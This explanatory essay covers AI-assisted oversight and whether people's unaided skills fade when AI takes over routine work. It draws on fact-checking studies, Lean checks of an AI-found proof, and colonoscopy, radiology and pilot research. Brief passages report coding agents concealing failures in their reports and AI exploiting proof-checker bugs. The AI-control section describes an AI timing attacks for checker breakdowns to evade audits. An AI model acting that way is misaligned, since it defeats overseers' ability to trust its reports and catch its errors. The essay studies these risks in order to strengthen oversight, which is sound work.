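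Quotations probably mislead people less than verdicts because they could be sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. The AI misjudged two in five of the 280 sentences, which were the ones it found hardest, but its quotations came word for word from websites. Suppose a sentence states that a bridge opened in 1932, and the AI finds a page which says that builders finished the bridge in 1932 and the mayor opened it the next spring. The AI matches the year and rates the sentence accurate. A rater who sees only the quotation has to work out what it implies and may spot the mistake, while one who sees the verdict first can easily read the quotation as support for it.

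With quotations to help the human majority, the combined accuracy of people and AI reached 91.3%. Some of that gain probably came from practice, because the researchers had opened this round to people who had taken part before. In a later round, experienced raters without help brought the combined figure to 90.3%. By then the average individual was right about 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% at the start, although some of the rise may have come from weaker raters dropping out. Quotations no longer made a detectable difference to these raters, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A team that gives its overseers AI help therefore needs to retest that help as the overseers gain experience.

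The experiment is a limited model of overseeing superior work because the raters could have done all of the research themselves. The AI mostly saved them the searching. A quotation from a paper on algebraic geometry would not help a rater who cannot understand it.

### Harder questions

Xu and colleagues extended the approach to 1,886 questions from nine sources, including questions about graduate-level science, long documents, and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving someone. The raters were again members of the public, and many of the questions were too hard for them. On the graduate science questions, the raters' majority vote was right 44.3% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the AI, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

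Combining human and AI answers by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference far too small for the study to distinguish from chance. The combination rules kept the AI's answer for at least 93% of the questions. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so an overseer could not have used any confidence threshold to choose which of those cases to examine.

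The researchers also tried dividing the AI's least certain questions into subtasks, as Shi and colleagues later did. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long documents, fell by 42 points on graduate science, and didn't change on deception. Each figure comes from about 30 questions or fewer, so the sizes of the changes mean little. The method failed on deception because the subtasks didn't address it. Given a conversation about gardening, the AI produced subtasks about the gardening advice and none about whether the assistant in the conversation was behaving deceptively, so a person could have answered every subtask correctly and still missed the deception.

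In their follow-up, Shi and colleagues had the AI state the overall aim and explain how each subtask served it. The people it helped still corrected fewer of its errors, including on safety tasks. Dividing a check into parts makes each part easier, but someone has to notice when the parts leave out the most important question.

### A proof that software checked

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, with no paper to explain them. Nobody could have read it all, but one day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

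People can check a formal proof that they could not have produced. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A small program inside Lean, called the kernel, tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. The test is mechanical, so the kernel can check a proof of any length that fits on the computer, even if no one understands the proof's strategy.

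Writing proofs that a machine can check used to be too slow for most purposes. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took roughly 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. AI has made it practical to demand such proofs, including from AI.

If the kernel works properly, its approval guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, the assumptions that the proof starts from. People still have to check that the statement is the right one. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a simple example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his Xena blog. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. If someone writes this in Lean for all "natural numbers", Lean accepts the statement as meaningful,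 but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That mistake would come to light, since nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who heard that the paper came with Lean code might still assume a computer had checked the whole result.

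The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because a formal statement of it existed in Mathlib, Lean's main library, before anyone had a proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, experts in both Lean and number theory had examined it, and nobody had shaped it to suit Alpöge's argument. Other results are harder to state. One AI-written proof is of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

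The next task was to show that Alpöge's code proved Mathlib's statement and not an altered version. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the official statement, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code matched it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib used in the check was byte-for-byte identical to the official one. Without this confirmation, someone could have changed the definition of a term in the statement while leaving its wording intact.

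People also had to rule out hidden assumptions. Lean allows new axioms, and a proof that declared the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom would pass the kernel. Sutherland found that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein separately reached the same result in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and also explained why the formal statements mean what number theorists take them to mean.

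The kernel might contain a bug, too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models found several bugs in Lean's kernel and similar programs during 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. The volunteers guarded against this by running several independently written checkers on an exported copy of the proof, where malicious code in the original files could not interfere. One of these checkers, written by Breitner, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

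Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code, an Anthropic product, to check a proof that Claude had helped to find. That would be worrying if others had to trust their reports, but Rubinstein published the scripts so that others could repeat the checks, and dozens of people compiled the code themselves and obtained the same exported proof.

None of this required anyone to understand why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein's draft guide to the proof, written with three AI systems, is 265 pages long and still does not prove thirteen of the steps it uses. Mathematicians can rely on the theorem now, but they must understand the argument before they can adapt it to other problems.

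### Code written by agents

Few people who review an agent's code have a specification as settled as Mathlib's statement. Suppose a charity asks a coding agent for a program that removes duplicates from its mailing list. A developer could state the requirement as "no two entries in the result share an email address", and software could prove that the program meets it. A program that deletes the whole list would also meet it. The developer could add that every address in the original list must appear in the result, but a couple who share an address would still lose one of their two entries, and the charity may want to write to both. No proof checker can reveal that problem, because nobody has written down what the charity wants.

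Developers therefore rely on partial checks, and can come to treat them as complete. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues of experienced developers who oversaw coding agents. The developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time and often work. But agents sometimes depart from their plans or give reports that conceal failures, and tests miss silent defects in cases that nobody thought to test.

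The same study found that developers become mentally distant from code they did not write, which makes even simple faults harder to find and fix. Expertise protects less outside its usual range, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. Mitchell and colleagues use these findings to argue that current agents undermine the oversight they depend on. The shortcuts support part of that argument, but they don't show how many more errors get through.

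People can also feel sure of an answer they couldn't defend. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months, with 21 to 36 participants each time. Participants worked on four mathematical problems, ranging from a simple percentage to finding the best solution under several constraints. They could use ChatGPT, and those who did said whether they thought their answer was right and whether they could prove it.

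On the most complex problem, 47.8% of answers were right, but 82.4% of people believed their answer was right and 68.6% thought they could prove it. Some people therefore trusted an answer they admitted they couldn't verify. Over the six months, use of AI became almost universal, while people's confidence that they could verify answers fell on the harder problems.

The researchers marked the answers objectively, but participants reported their own confidence, and someone who says they can prove an answer may be wrong about that too. The groups were small and their membership changed between surveys, which could account for the fall. The study had no comparison group without AI, so it can't show that using AI caused either gap. It also didn't involve code, which a developer can at least test by running it.

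### What the overseer still has to be good at

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, argue that as AI overtakes people on well-defined tasks, the human contribution should move towards specifying and verifying work. They add that this shift appears in experiments but is barely visible yet in jobs data.

Stating what is wanted takes knowledge of the subject, but less than doing the work does. Loeffler and Stoll could state the Riemann hypothesis in Lean without being able to prove it. A fundraiser who knows that couples share email addresses can correct the requirement for the mailing list without being able to program.

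A good test is one that the work would fail if it were wrong. An agent that writes both the program and its tests may build the same misunderstanding into each, and then passing the tests proves little. The charity's developer would learn more by making up a short list that includes a couple who share an address and writing down the correct result before running the program. The volunteers who checked the Riemann proof took a similar precaution when they compared it with a statement that Alpöge had not written.

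People seem to get better at judging evidence with practice, if the gains among Jain and colleagues' raters reflect learning. But those raters judged short quotations in ordinary language. An overseer of specialist research also has to know which sources are reliable and what conclusions a result can support, and that takes training in the field.

The hardest skill may be recognising what a check leaves out, because nothing in a passed check shows that something is missing. This is a kind of unaided detection in which the overseer looks for a gap in the check instead of an error in the work. Overseers can practise it by asking how work that passed the check could still be wrong. The mailing list might be missing an entry for one of the couple, and in the conversation about gardening, a dishonest assistant could still give good gardening advice.

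These studies don't show that people can do all this well without being able to do the underlying work. Dissanayake and colleagues' small experiment suggests that for code they can't, since advanced programmers resolved far more of the silent defects than beginners did. Developers who stop writing code could therefore lose some of the skill they need to choose good tests for it.

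## Whether unaided skill fades when AI does the routine work

Before modern AI, Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating industrial plants and aircraft can wear away the skills people need to supervise them. Engineers automate a process because a machine controls it better than a person does, then ask the person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. An experienced operator who changes a setting by hand makes few moves, and the process settles smoothly at its new level. After a long period of only watching, the same operator may overshoot and make the process oscillate, and then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from their own correction. They also take over only when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual despite having had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated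 systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training people.

### Four problems that look alike

Someone who performs badly when the AI is off may not have lost a skill. Their poor performance has at least four possible explanations, and each calls for a different remedy.

- Deskilling: the person could once do the task and has forgotten how. Bainbridge's remedy is practice, either a short period of manual control in every shift or time on a simulator.
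- Never having learned: Bainbridge noticed that the people watching automated plants in 1983 had once run such plants by hand, and that their successors would not have done. A refresher course can't restore what was never there. Newcomers have to do the task themselves, with feedback.
- Lower effort: the person still has the skill but searches less hard, having grown used to a machine that catches things. More training would miss the point. They need a reason to search, such as a clear warning that the AI is off.
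- Having lost track of the situation: operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly lacks that knowledge, however skilled they are. They need time to catch up, or a system that shuts itself down safely.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) distinguishes losing competence and losing track from automation bias, which affects people while the AI is switched on.

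The clearest case of deskilling involves older software rather than AI, for which the evidence is harder to interpret. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. When they had to work without it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Did Polish endoscopists lose their skill?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's performance is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres adopted an AI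 that marks growths on the screen. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Without AI, detection fell by 6.0 points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior", according to The Hospitalist.

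Only part of this study is randomised, although some reviews call the study randomised without qualification. It was part of a trial that switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the bottom two rows come close to a randomised comparison. By a rough calculation, the three-point difference between them could be due to chance. The claim about lost skill depends on the top two rows, which compare different patients at different times.

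Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers possible differences between the earlier and later patients the main weakness. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. But Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. They did nearly twice as many diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period as in the first. People who had been able to wait may have been healthier in ways the records don't show. For more than a third of all patients, the records don't give the reason for the examination.

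Zhou also points out that nobody reported withdrawal times. Doctors inspect the bowel mainly while withdrawing the camera, and they find less when they hurry. Without those times, we can't tell a doctor who has become worse at recognising adenomas from one who now spends less time looking.

Margondai and colleagues raise a third, weaker objection. Neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which they find difficult to square with a real loss of skill. But adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the fall in the main measure. This fall was not significant because the estimate is less precise. The number of advanced adenomas did stay level, but they are so rare that the data would also fit a drop of nearly half.

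Two other features of the results give more cause for doubt. First, the fall was very uneven. Among the five female doctors, detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while among the 14 male doctors it went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The centres that started highest also fell furthest, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Second, detection with the AI on was no higher than before the centres introduced it, although earlier trials had found that such systems raise detection. Either the doctors had declined so far that the AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would also explain part of the apparent loss of skill.

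Even if the fall was real, deskilling would be an unlikely explanation, because the doctors went on working without AI for nearly half of their later patients, and three months is a short time in which to forget a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when an AI was also looking for growths. On this explanation, the fall would reflect lower effort or a changed habit of searching. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, call it skill reallocation instead. They suggest that doctors may give less attention to spotting growths and more to exposing every fold of the bowel. They argue that this is harmful only if nobody preserves the skill needed when the AI is absent or wrong. The reallocation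 is a conjecture, because the study has no data on how well doctors exposed the bowel.

In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as hypothesis-generating and ask for proper trials. According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, the senior author, Yuichi Mori, suggests that earlier trials may have compared AI with doctors whose skills had already declined from regular AI use. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before. The possibility is still a good reason for an organisation to measure its staff's unaided performance before introducing AI.

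### Three years without a decline

A longer study found the opposite. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at a single centre from 2021 to 2023. Half of the examination rooms had AI, and doctors worked in both kinds. The analysis covered 4,712 colonoscopies and matched patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. Detection without AI did not decline over the three years. Doctors who started with a detection rate of 25% or more improved even when the AI was off, and the others stayed about the same.

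An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), goes too far in calling this study the first robust evidence that long-term use of AI does not deskill doctors. The study excluded examinations by novices, and its authors included developers of the AI. It also had no group of doctors who never used AI, so we don't know how much the doctors would have improved anyway. The matching was imperfect too. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura and colleagues accept that doctors found more invasive cancers in the group without AI (31, compared with 16) and think that unmeasured differences between the patients most likely explain this.

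In both studies, doctors kept doing about half of their work without AI. If lack of practice had lowered detection in Poland, three years of the same mix should have lowered it at least as much at Okumura's centre. The studies suggest that experts who regularly work without AI don't necessarily lose their skill, but neither shows what happens to experts who stop working without it altogether.

### Radiologists who stopped using AI

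Three senior radiologists came closer to that situation. *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* (2026) reports that they read 980 chest CT scans before they had any AI for such scans. They then routinely used AI for about 26 months to find lung nodules, small spots that are occasionally early cancers. After giving it up, they reread the same scans without AI, and again after three months of working without it.

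| Reading | Scans with at least one nodule reported |
|---|---|
| Before any AI | 37.8% |
| Just after stopping | 26.5% |
| After three months without AI | 43.2% |

The scans were identical each time, so a change in patients can't explain the fall, though it might in Poland. But the radiologists may have taken less trouble over the later readings, which were for research and used the images alone, than over the original reports, which were part of patients' care. The second and third readings took place under the same conditions, however, and the rate still rose by 17 points between them. The rise might partly reflect the radiologists' memory of the scans or a determination to do better. No comparison group kept using AI and reread the scans on the same dates.

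The study also did not establish which nodules were real, so it measures only how often the radiologists reported nodules, and some of the additional reports in the last reading may have been false alarms. Most of the change was in nodules of 5 mm or less, which are usually harmless. A radiologist who has left nodules this small to the software for two years may stop reporting them but still be able to see them.

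Within three months of ordinary work, the radiologists recovered whatever they had lost. This is reassuring for a planned return to unaided reading, but less so for a sudden AI failure, because their reporting was at its lowest just after they stopped using the AI.

### Giving up sooner

Randomised experiments can show more clearly that AI causes a change. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, cite one that found a lasting drop in undergraduates' performance after AI-assisted coursework. They recruited 1,222 people online for three much shorter experiments of their own, each about 15 minutes long. Some participants had a chatbot that could give the full answer to each problem, and others had no AI. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. Participants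 could skip a problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

| Final problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the gap. The researchers dropped people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could meet that threshold by copying its answers. The second experiment instead screened people with a short unaided test at the start, and the gap was six points rather than 17. The difference in skipping in the second experiment could be due to chance.

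The gap isn't deskilling, because people don't forget fractions in 15 minutes. Part of it is lower effort. If everyone who skipped a problem because of the AI would otherwise have solved it, skipping would account for about half of the gap in each experiment. The rest may be missed practice, since the people without AI had just worked through a series of similar problems by themselves.

How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people who had no AI. The groups had done about equally well on the opening test, but people chose how to use the chatbot, and those who ask for answers may be more likely to give up even without AI. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so the effect could fade within an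 hour or build up over months of use. A doctor or engineer who is responsible for the result also has more reason to persist than a participant paid a flat fee to solve fraction problems.

### Never learning to find the fault

Newcomers face a different risk, because AI may let them finish work without learning how to do it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's main ideas. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills because people need them to check AI-written code.

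Programmers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while those who worked without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where the research took place. Using AI did not save a significant amount of time. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the errors that programmers without AI ran into and had to fix themselves.

They also watched recordings of the programmers at work and sorted those with AI into six groups.

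| How they used the AI | Programmers | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 24% |

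Each group had only two to seven people, so the individual scores mean little, and better programmers may have chosen better methods. The broad pattern fits the fractions experiment, in which people who asked for hints did better than those who asked for answers. It also suggests that the amount of code an AI wrote is a poor guide to what the programmer learned. The two highest scorers also let the AI write their code, but then asked it questions until they understood the code.

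This experiment measured what people learned in about half an hour from a chatbot. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm because they require less thought from their users. Calculators give some reason for hope, since Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that they improved pupils' skills. But pupils using a calculator still have to decide which calculation to do, and a coding agent can take over that decision too.

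### What pilots keep and what they lose

Researchers have studied this problem longest in aviation, and their results suggest that some parts of a skill fade sooner than others. Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator in 2014. According to a summary by Margondai and colleagues, the pilots' manual control remained largely intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Gan and Gan cite a 1998 review of many kinds of work that also found that cognitive skills decayed faster than physical ones when people didn't use them.

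Manual skill still needs practice. Gan and Gan describe another study, which tested 126 randomly chosen airline pilots and found that recent flying was a better predictor than total experience of how well they could land by hand. Long experience may therefore be a poor guarantee that an expert can take over today.

These results matter for oversight because overseeing AI mostly takes the kind of skill that faded in the simulator. A programmer who can still write a tidy function but can't work out why an agent's program loses data is like a pilot who can still hold the aircraft level but can't work out which instrument has failed. The comparison is only suggestive, because the pilots had to diagnose faults while flying. Some of their difficulty may have come from losing track of the flight, which more practice at diagnosis would not fix.

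### Which of an overseer's skills are at risk

All of this research tests people without AI, while an overseer usually works with the AI switched on. The results apply most directly to oversight when they measure unaided detection, because a doctor who searches less well alone will probably also search less well for what the AI has missed. But the decline may not extend to the AI's misses. Suppose an AI marks 90 of every 100 adenomas, and a doctor working alone used to find 70 of the 100 but now finds 55. If the AI marks all 15 that the doctor no longer finds, the doctor has become a worse substitute for the AI during a breakdown but still catches as many of its misses as before. If the AI misses some of those 15, oversight has become weaker even while the AI is working. Neither the colonoscopy studies nor the lung study separated the findings the AI would mark from those it would miss.

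The closest evidence on intervening in time comes from the pilots' difficulty deciding what to do next and Bainbridge's point about losing track. Someone who oversees coding agents but hasn't followed what they were doing may not know when to stop them, even if the overseer's programming skills are intact.

Researchers have hardly measured whether people lose the ability to adjudicate when AI does the routine work. Either result is plausible. Replacing the second reader of mammograms with AI increases the number of disputes, so arbiters would get more practice at settling them. But their judgement may also rest on years of routine reading, as Public Health England assumed when it required arbiters to keep up a large volume of it. If AI takes over most of that reading, future arbiters may have far less experience to draw on. The programmers' quiz comes nearest to testing whether the ability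 to adjudicate fades, since people had to explain what was wrong with code, but they were only beginning to learn the skill it measured.

Reliance judgement differs from the other skills because people can only learn how an AI tends to behave by working with it. Using the AI gives them practice, provided they find out when it was wrong. They also need to know how good their own judgement is, and Liu and colleagues suggest that people who seldom work alone never find out what they are capable of. Their experiments did not test that idea. To test it, a study would have to give people similar cases where they disagree with an AI's answer, before and after a long period of using it, and check whether they had become better or worse at knowing when to trust themselves.

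## Deciding how much unaided skill to keep, and testing it

Keeping a skill in practice costs money. A radiologist who reads mammograms without AI gets through fewer of them, and a programmer working by hand may spend an afternoon looking for a fault that an agent would find in minutes. But some skills may fade, or never form, when AI does the routine work, so an organisation has to decide which ones are worth the cost.

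### Keep the skill, or design the work so that nobody needs it

One answer is to keep people able to do the whole task alone, so that they can take over when the AI goes offline or becomes unreliable. Skilled people are also needed to notice drift, which is a change in the AI's accuracy as the work changes, for instance when a clinic buys a new X-ray machine. An organisation can't produce an experienced radiologist at short notice, so it must have the skill before it knows it will need it. It also needs skilled people to test the AI, since someone independent has to establish the right answers.

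The opposite answer is to let people stop practising what the AI does better, and to arrange the work so that people and the AI each handle the cases the other does badly. Practising tasks the AI has mastered takes staff time away from cases where they could improve on its work. Unaided skill kept in reserve may also be of little use. If the AI is far better than people at a task, even well-practised people will miss many errors when the AI breaks down, and postponing the work may be safer.

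Pesapane comes close to this view in his proposed syllabus for trainee radiologists. Its nine competencies include distinguishing a score from a probability, noticing when one has started to read faster, and writing a line about every disagreement with the AI, but none is about finding the cancer. He thinks competing with machines at detection is uninteresting and, for narrow tasks, increasingly settled. He cites computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that American clinics adopted widely, as a warning. Studies of hundreds of thousands of women later failed to show the benefit everyone had assumed, and he puts much of the blame on how clinics evaluated the software and read alongside it.

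Yet the first item on his syllabus is to form a reading before opening the AI's output, which is pointless for someone who can't find a cancer unaided. A record of disagreements can show where the AI fails, but only if the reader is sometimes right. When the human's job is to catch what the AI misses, the human uses unaided detection every day, and both positions imply keeping that skill. They disagree about skills that matter only when the AI stops working.

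They also differ on drift. People who can't read a mammogram can detect some drift from a table of recall rates. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of monitoring systemic oversight. But if the AI began to miss more cancers while flagging the same number of women, the table would look normal.

### How a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan, an economist and a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, have built a mathematical model of how much unaided skill to keep. In the model, an organisation looks for one specified kind of error, such as a code change that loses customers' data. It has three sources of evidence: what anyone could see without special training, the skill of its staff, and an automated checker. More evidence from any of them raises the share of errors the organisation catches at a given rate of false alarms.

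Because the sources add together, a good checker makes extra skill less useful. If a team that catches half of the errors by itself increased its skill by two fifths, it would catch 11 more errors in every 100 without a checker, according to a calculation from the model's formula. With a good checker it would catch about two more in 100, and with an excellent one about one more in 1,000.

Skill also declines, by 15% per period in Gan and Gan's illustration. The organisation can replace it through training or by leaving some routine work to people, choosing the amounts that minimise its total costs, including the harm from missed errors. After it buys a better checker, the last hour of practice no longer prevents enough harm to justify its cost, so the organisation cuts it. Routine practice disappears before training because, in the illustration, the first units of training cost less.

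The table compares three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. In each, the checker works for a long time before it fails.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught, checker working | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
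| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a model with invented parameters, and nobody has observed such rates in a real organisation. The length of a period is unspecified, so the ten periods of recovery could be ten weeks or ten years. The illustration also assumes that the checker is out of action a fifth of the time, which would be poor reliability for a product. The model shows that the reserve of unaided skill can be weak even when managers aren't complacent. Its managers foresee the loss of skill and bear all the harm from missed errors, but they still let detection during a breakdown fall almost to 12.6%, the rate that people without special training would achieve.

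The effect depends on two assumptions that an organisation would have to check. The first is that skill fades fast enough without practice to matter, which the studies of doctors and pilots suggest but don't settle. The second is that skill and the checker can substitute for each other. In the model, this always holds if the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%. Below that, a better checker can make skill more valuable in some cases where detection is poor, but not once the checker catches at least half of the errors without expert help.

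### An average or a minimum

Over a long history, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors and the one with the worst checker misses 15.0%, so the first has chosen well by its own standard. During breakdowns, however, the first misses 41.3% and the second 23.0%. An organisation that minimises its average losses gives rare breakdowns little weight. One that must catch a certain share of errors every day needs a different rule, which Gan and Gan call a floor.

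A floor on unaided skill can add little to costs. Suppose each organisation must always be able to catch at least half of the errors without its checker. Those with the two weaker checkers already keep enough skill, so their costs don't change. With the best checker, the floor raises the cost per period from 0.701 to about 0.807, in the model's arbitrary units, still well below the 1.203 with the intermediate checker. So on these numbers, organisations don't have to turn down a better AI to keep a reserve of skill. Keeping people in practice uses about a fifth of what the best checker saves over the intermediate one.

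Organisations may not do this unprompted. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm from its errors, because patients or customers bear the rest, keeps less than a quarter as much skill as one that bears all of it. Its detection rate at the start of a breakdown is 23% instead of 50%. Liability could correct that incentive, but even a fully liable organisation can keep too little skill if nobody has set a minimum.

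The pattern of breakdowns matters as well as their total length. Gan and Gan compare breakdowns that occur independently in each period with ones that tend to continue, with the checker down 20% of the time on average in both cases. When breakdowns tend to continue, the first unit of skill is worth more than twice as much during a breakdown as while the checker works. Readers can wait out a one-minute outage, but somebody has to decide what happens to patients during one that lasts days. A hospital therefore needs to know more than a supplier's promised uptime, since 99% could mean a one-minute outage several times a day or a single outage of three or four days a year.

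A floor also helps if an AI might cause harm deliberately. Research on AI control aims to limit the damage from an AI that tries to subvert its safeguards. In a common design, a weaker, trusted model chooses suspicious outputs for people to audit. Analyses of such designs have assumed that an audit always reveals an attack, but in Gan and Gan's framework that depends on the auditors' current skill. An AI that could choose when to attack would wait for the start of a breakdown, when the organisation with the best checker misses 78.5% of errors instead of 8.8%. A floor holds whenever the attack comes, but it gives no guarantee against a kind of error that nobody included in it, or against more outputs than people can inspect.

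### Measuring skill with d′

To set a floor, an organisation needs a measure of skill that caution can't distort. The share of errors caught won't do, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches them all. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of such judgements, uses the sensitivity index d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of errors the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases the reviewer flags. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, 1.282 for 90% and −1.645 for 5%. A reviewer who is only guessing flags errors and sound cases at the same rate, so their d′ is 0.

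The intermediate organisation in the illustration catches 50% of errors without its checker and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, so its d′ is 0 + 1.645 = 1.645. To catch 90% with no more false alarms, it would need a d′ of 2.926 (the sum of 1.282 and 1.645 before rounding).

The organisation needs about 3.4 times as much skill as it has, even though the d′ it needs, 2.926, is less than double its current 1.645. This is because evidence from independent sources adds up in squares of d′, which are 8.56 for the d′ it needs and 2.71 for the d′ it has. What untrained people could see accounts for 0.25 of each, leaving 8.31 for the skill it needs and 2.46 for the skill it has. A team guarding against deliberate attacks might want a 99% target, which would take 6.3 times as much skill as the organisation has.

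The same arithmetic can show how well people use an AI. If they fully used the AI's evidence, and that evidence was independent of their own, their squared d′ with the AI would equal their squared d′ without it plus the AI's squared d′. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues ran a Swedish experiment in which radiologists read mammograms first without AI and then with it, and they published enough data to try this calculation.

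| | Cancers flagged | Healthy women flagged | d′ | d′ squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 84% | 33% | 1.43 | 2.1 |
| AI alone | 69% | 4% | 2.25 | 5.0 |
| Radiologists with AI | 78% | 15% | 1.81 | 3.3 |

By this rough calculation, the AI could have added up to 5.0 but added only 1.2. Part of the shortfall must come from overlap, since the radiologists and the AI looked at the same images, and part may come from radiologists deferring to the AI or doubting it wrongly. The table also shows a limit of d′, which rose with the AI even though the radiologists became more cautious about raising an alarm and missed more cancers. A service worried about missed cancers has to set the false-alarm rate it will accept and then measure how many cancers its radiologists find at that rate.

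### Why a promise to retrain is not enough

If an organisation lets skill lapse and retrains people only after the AI fails, they have to make decisions during the retraining with whatever skill they have left.

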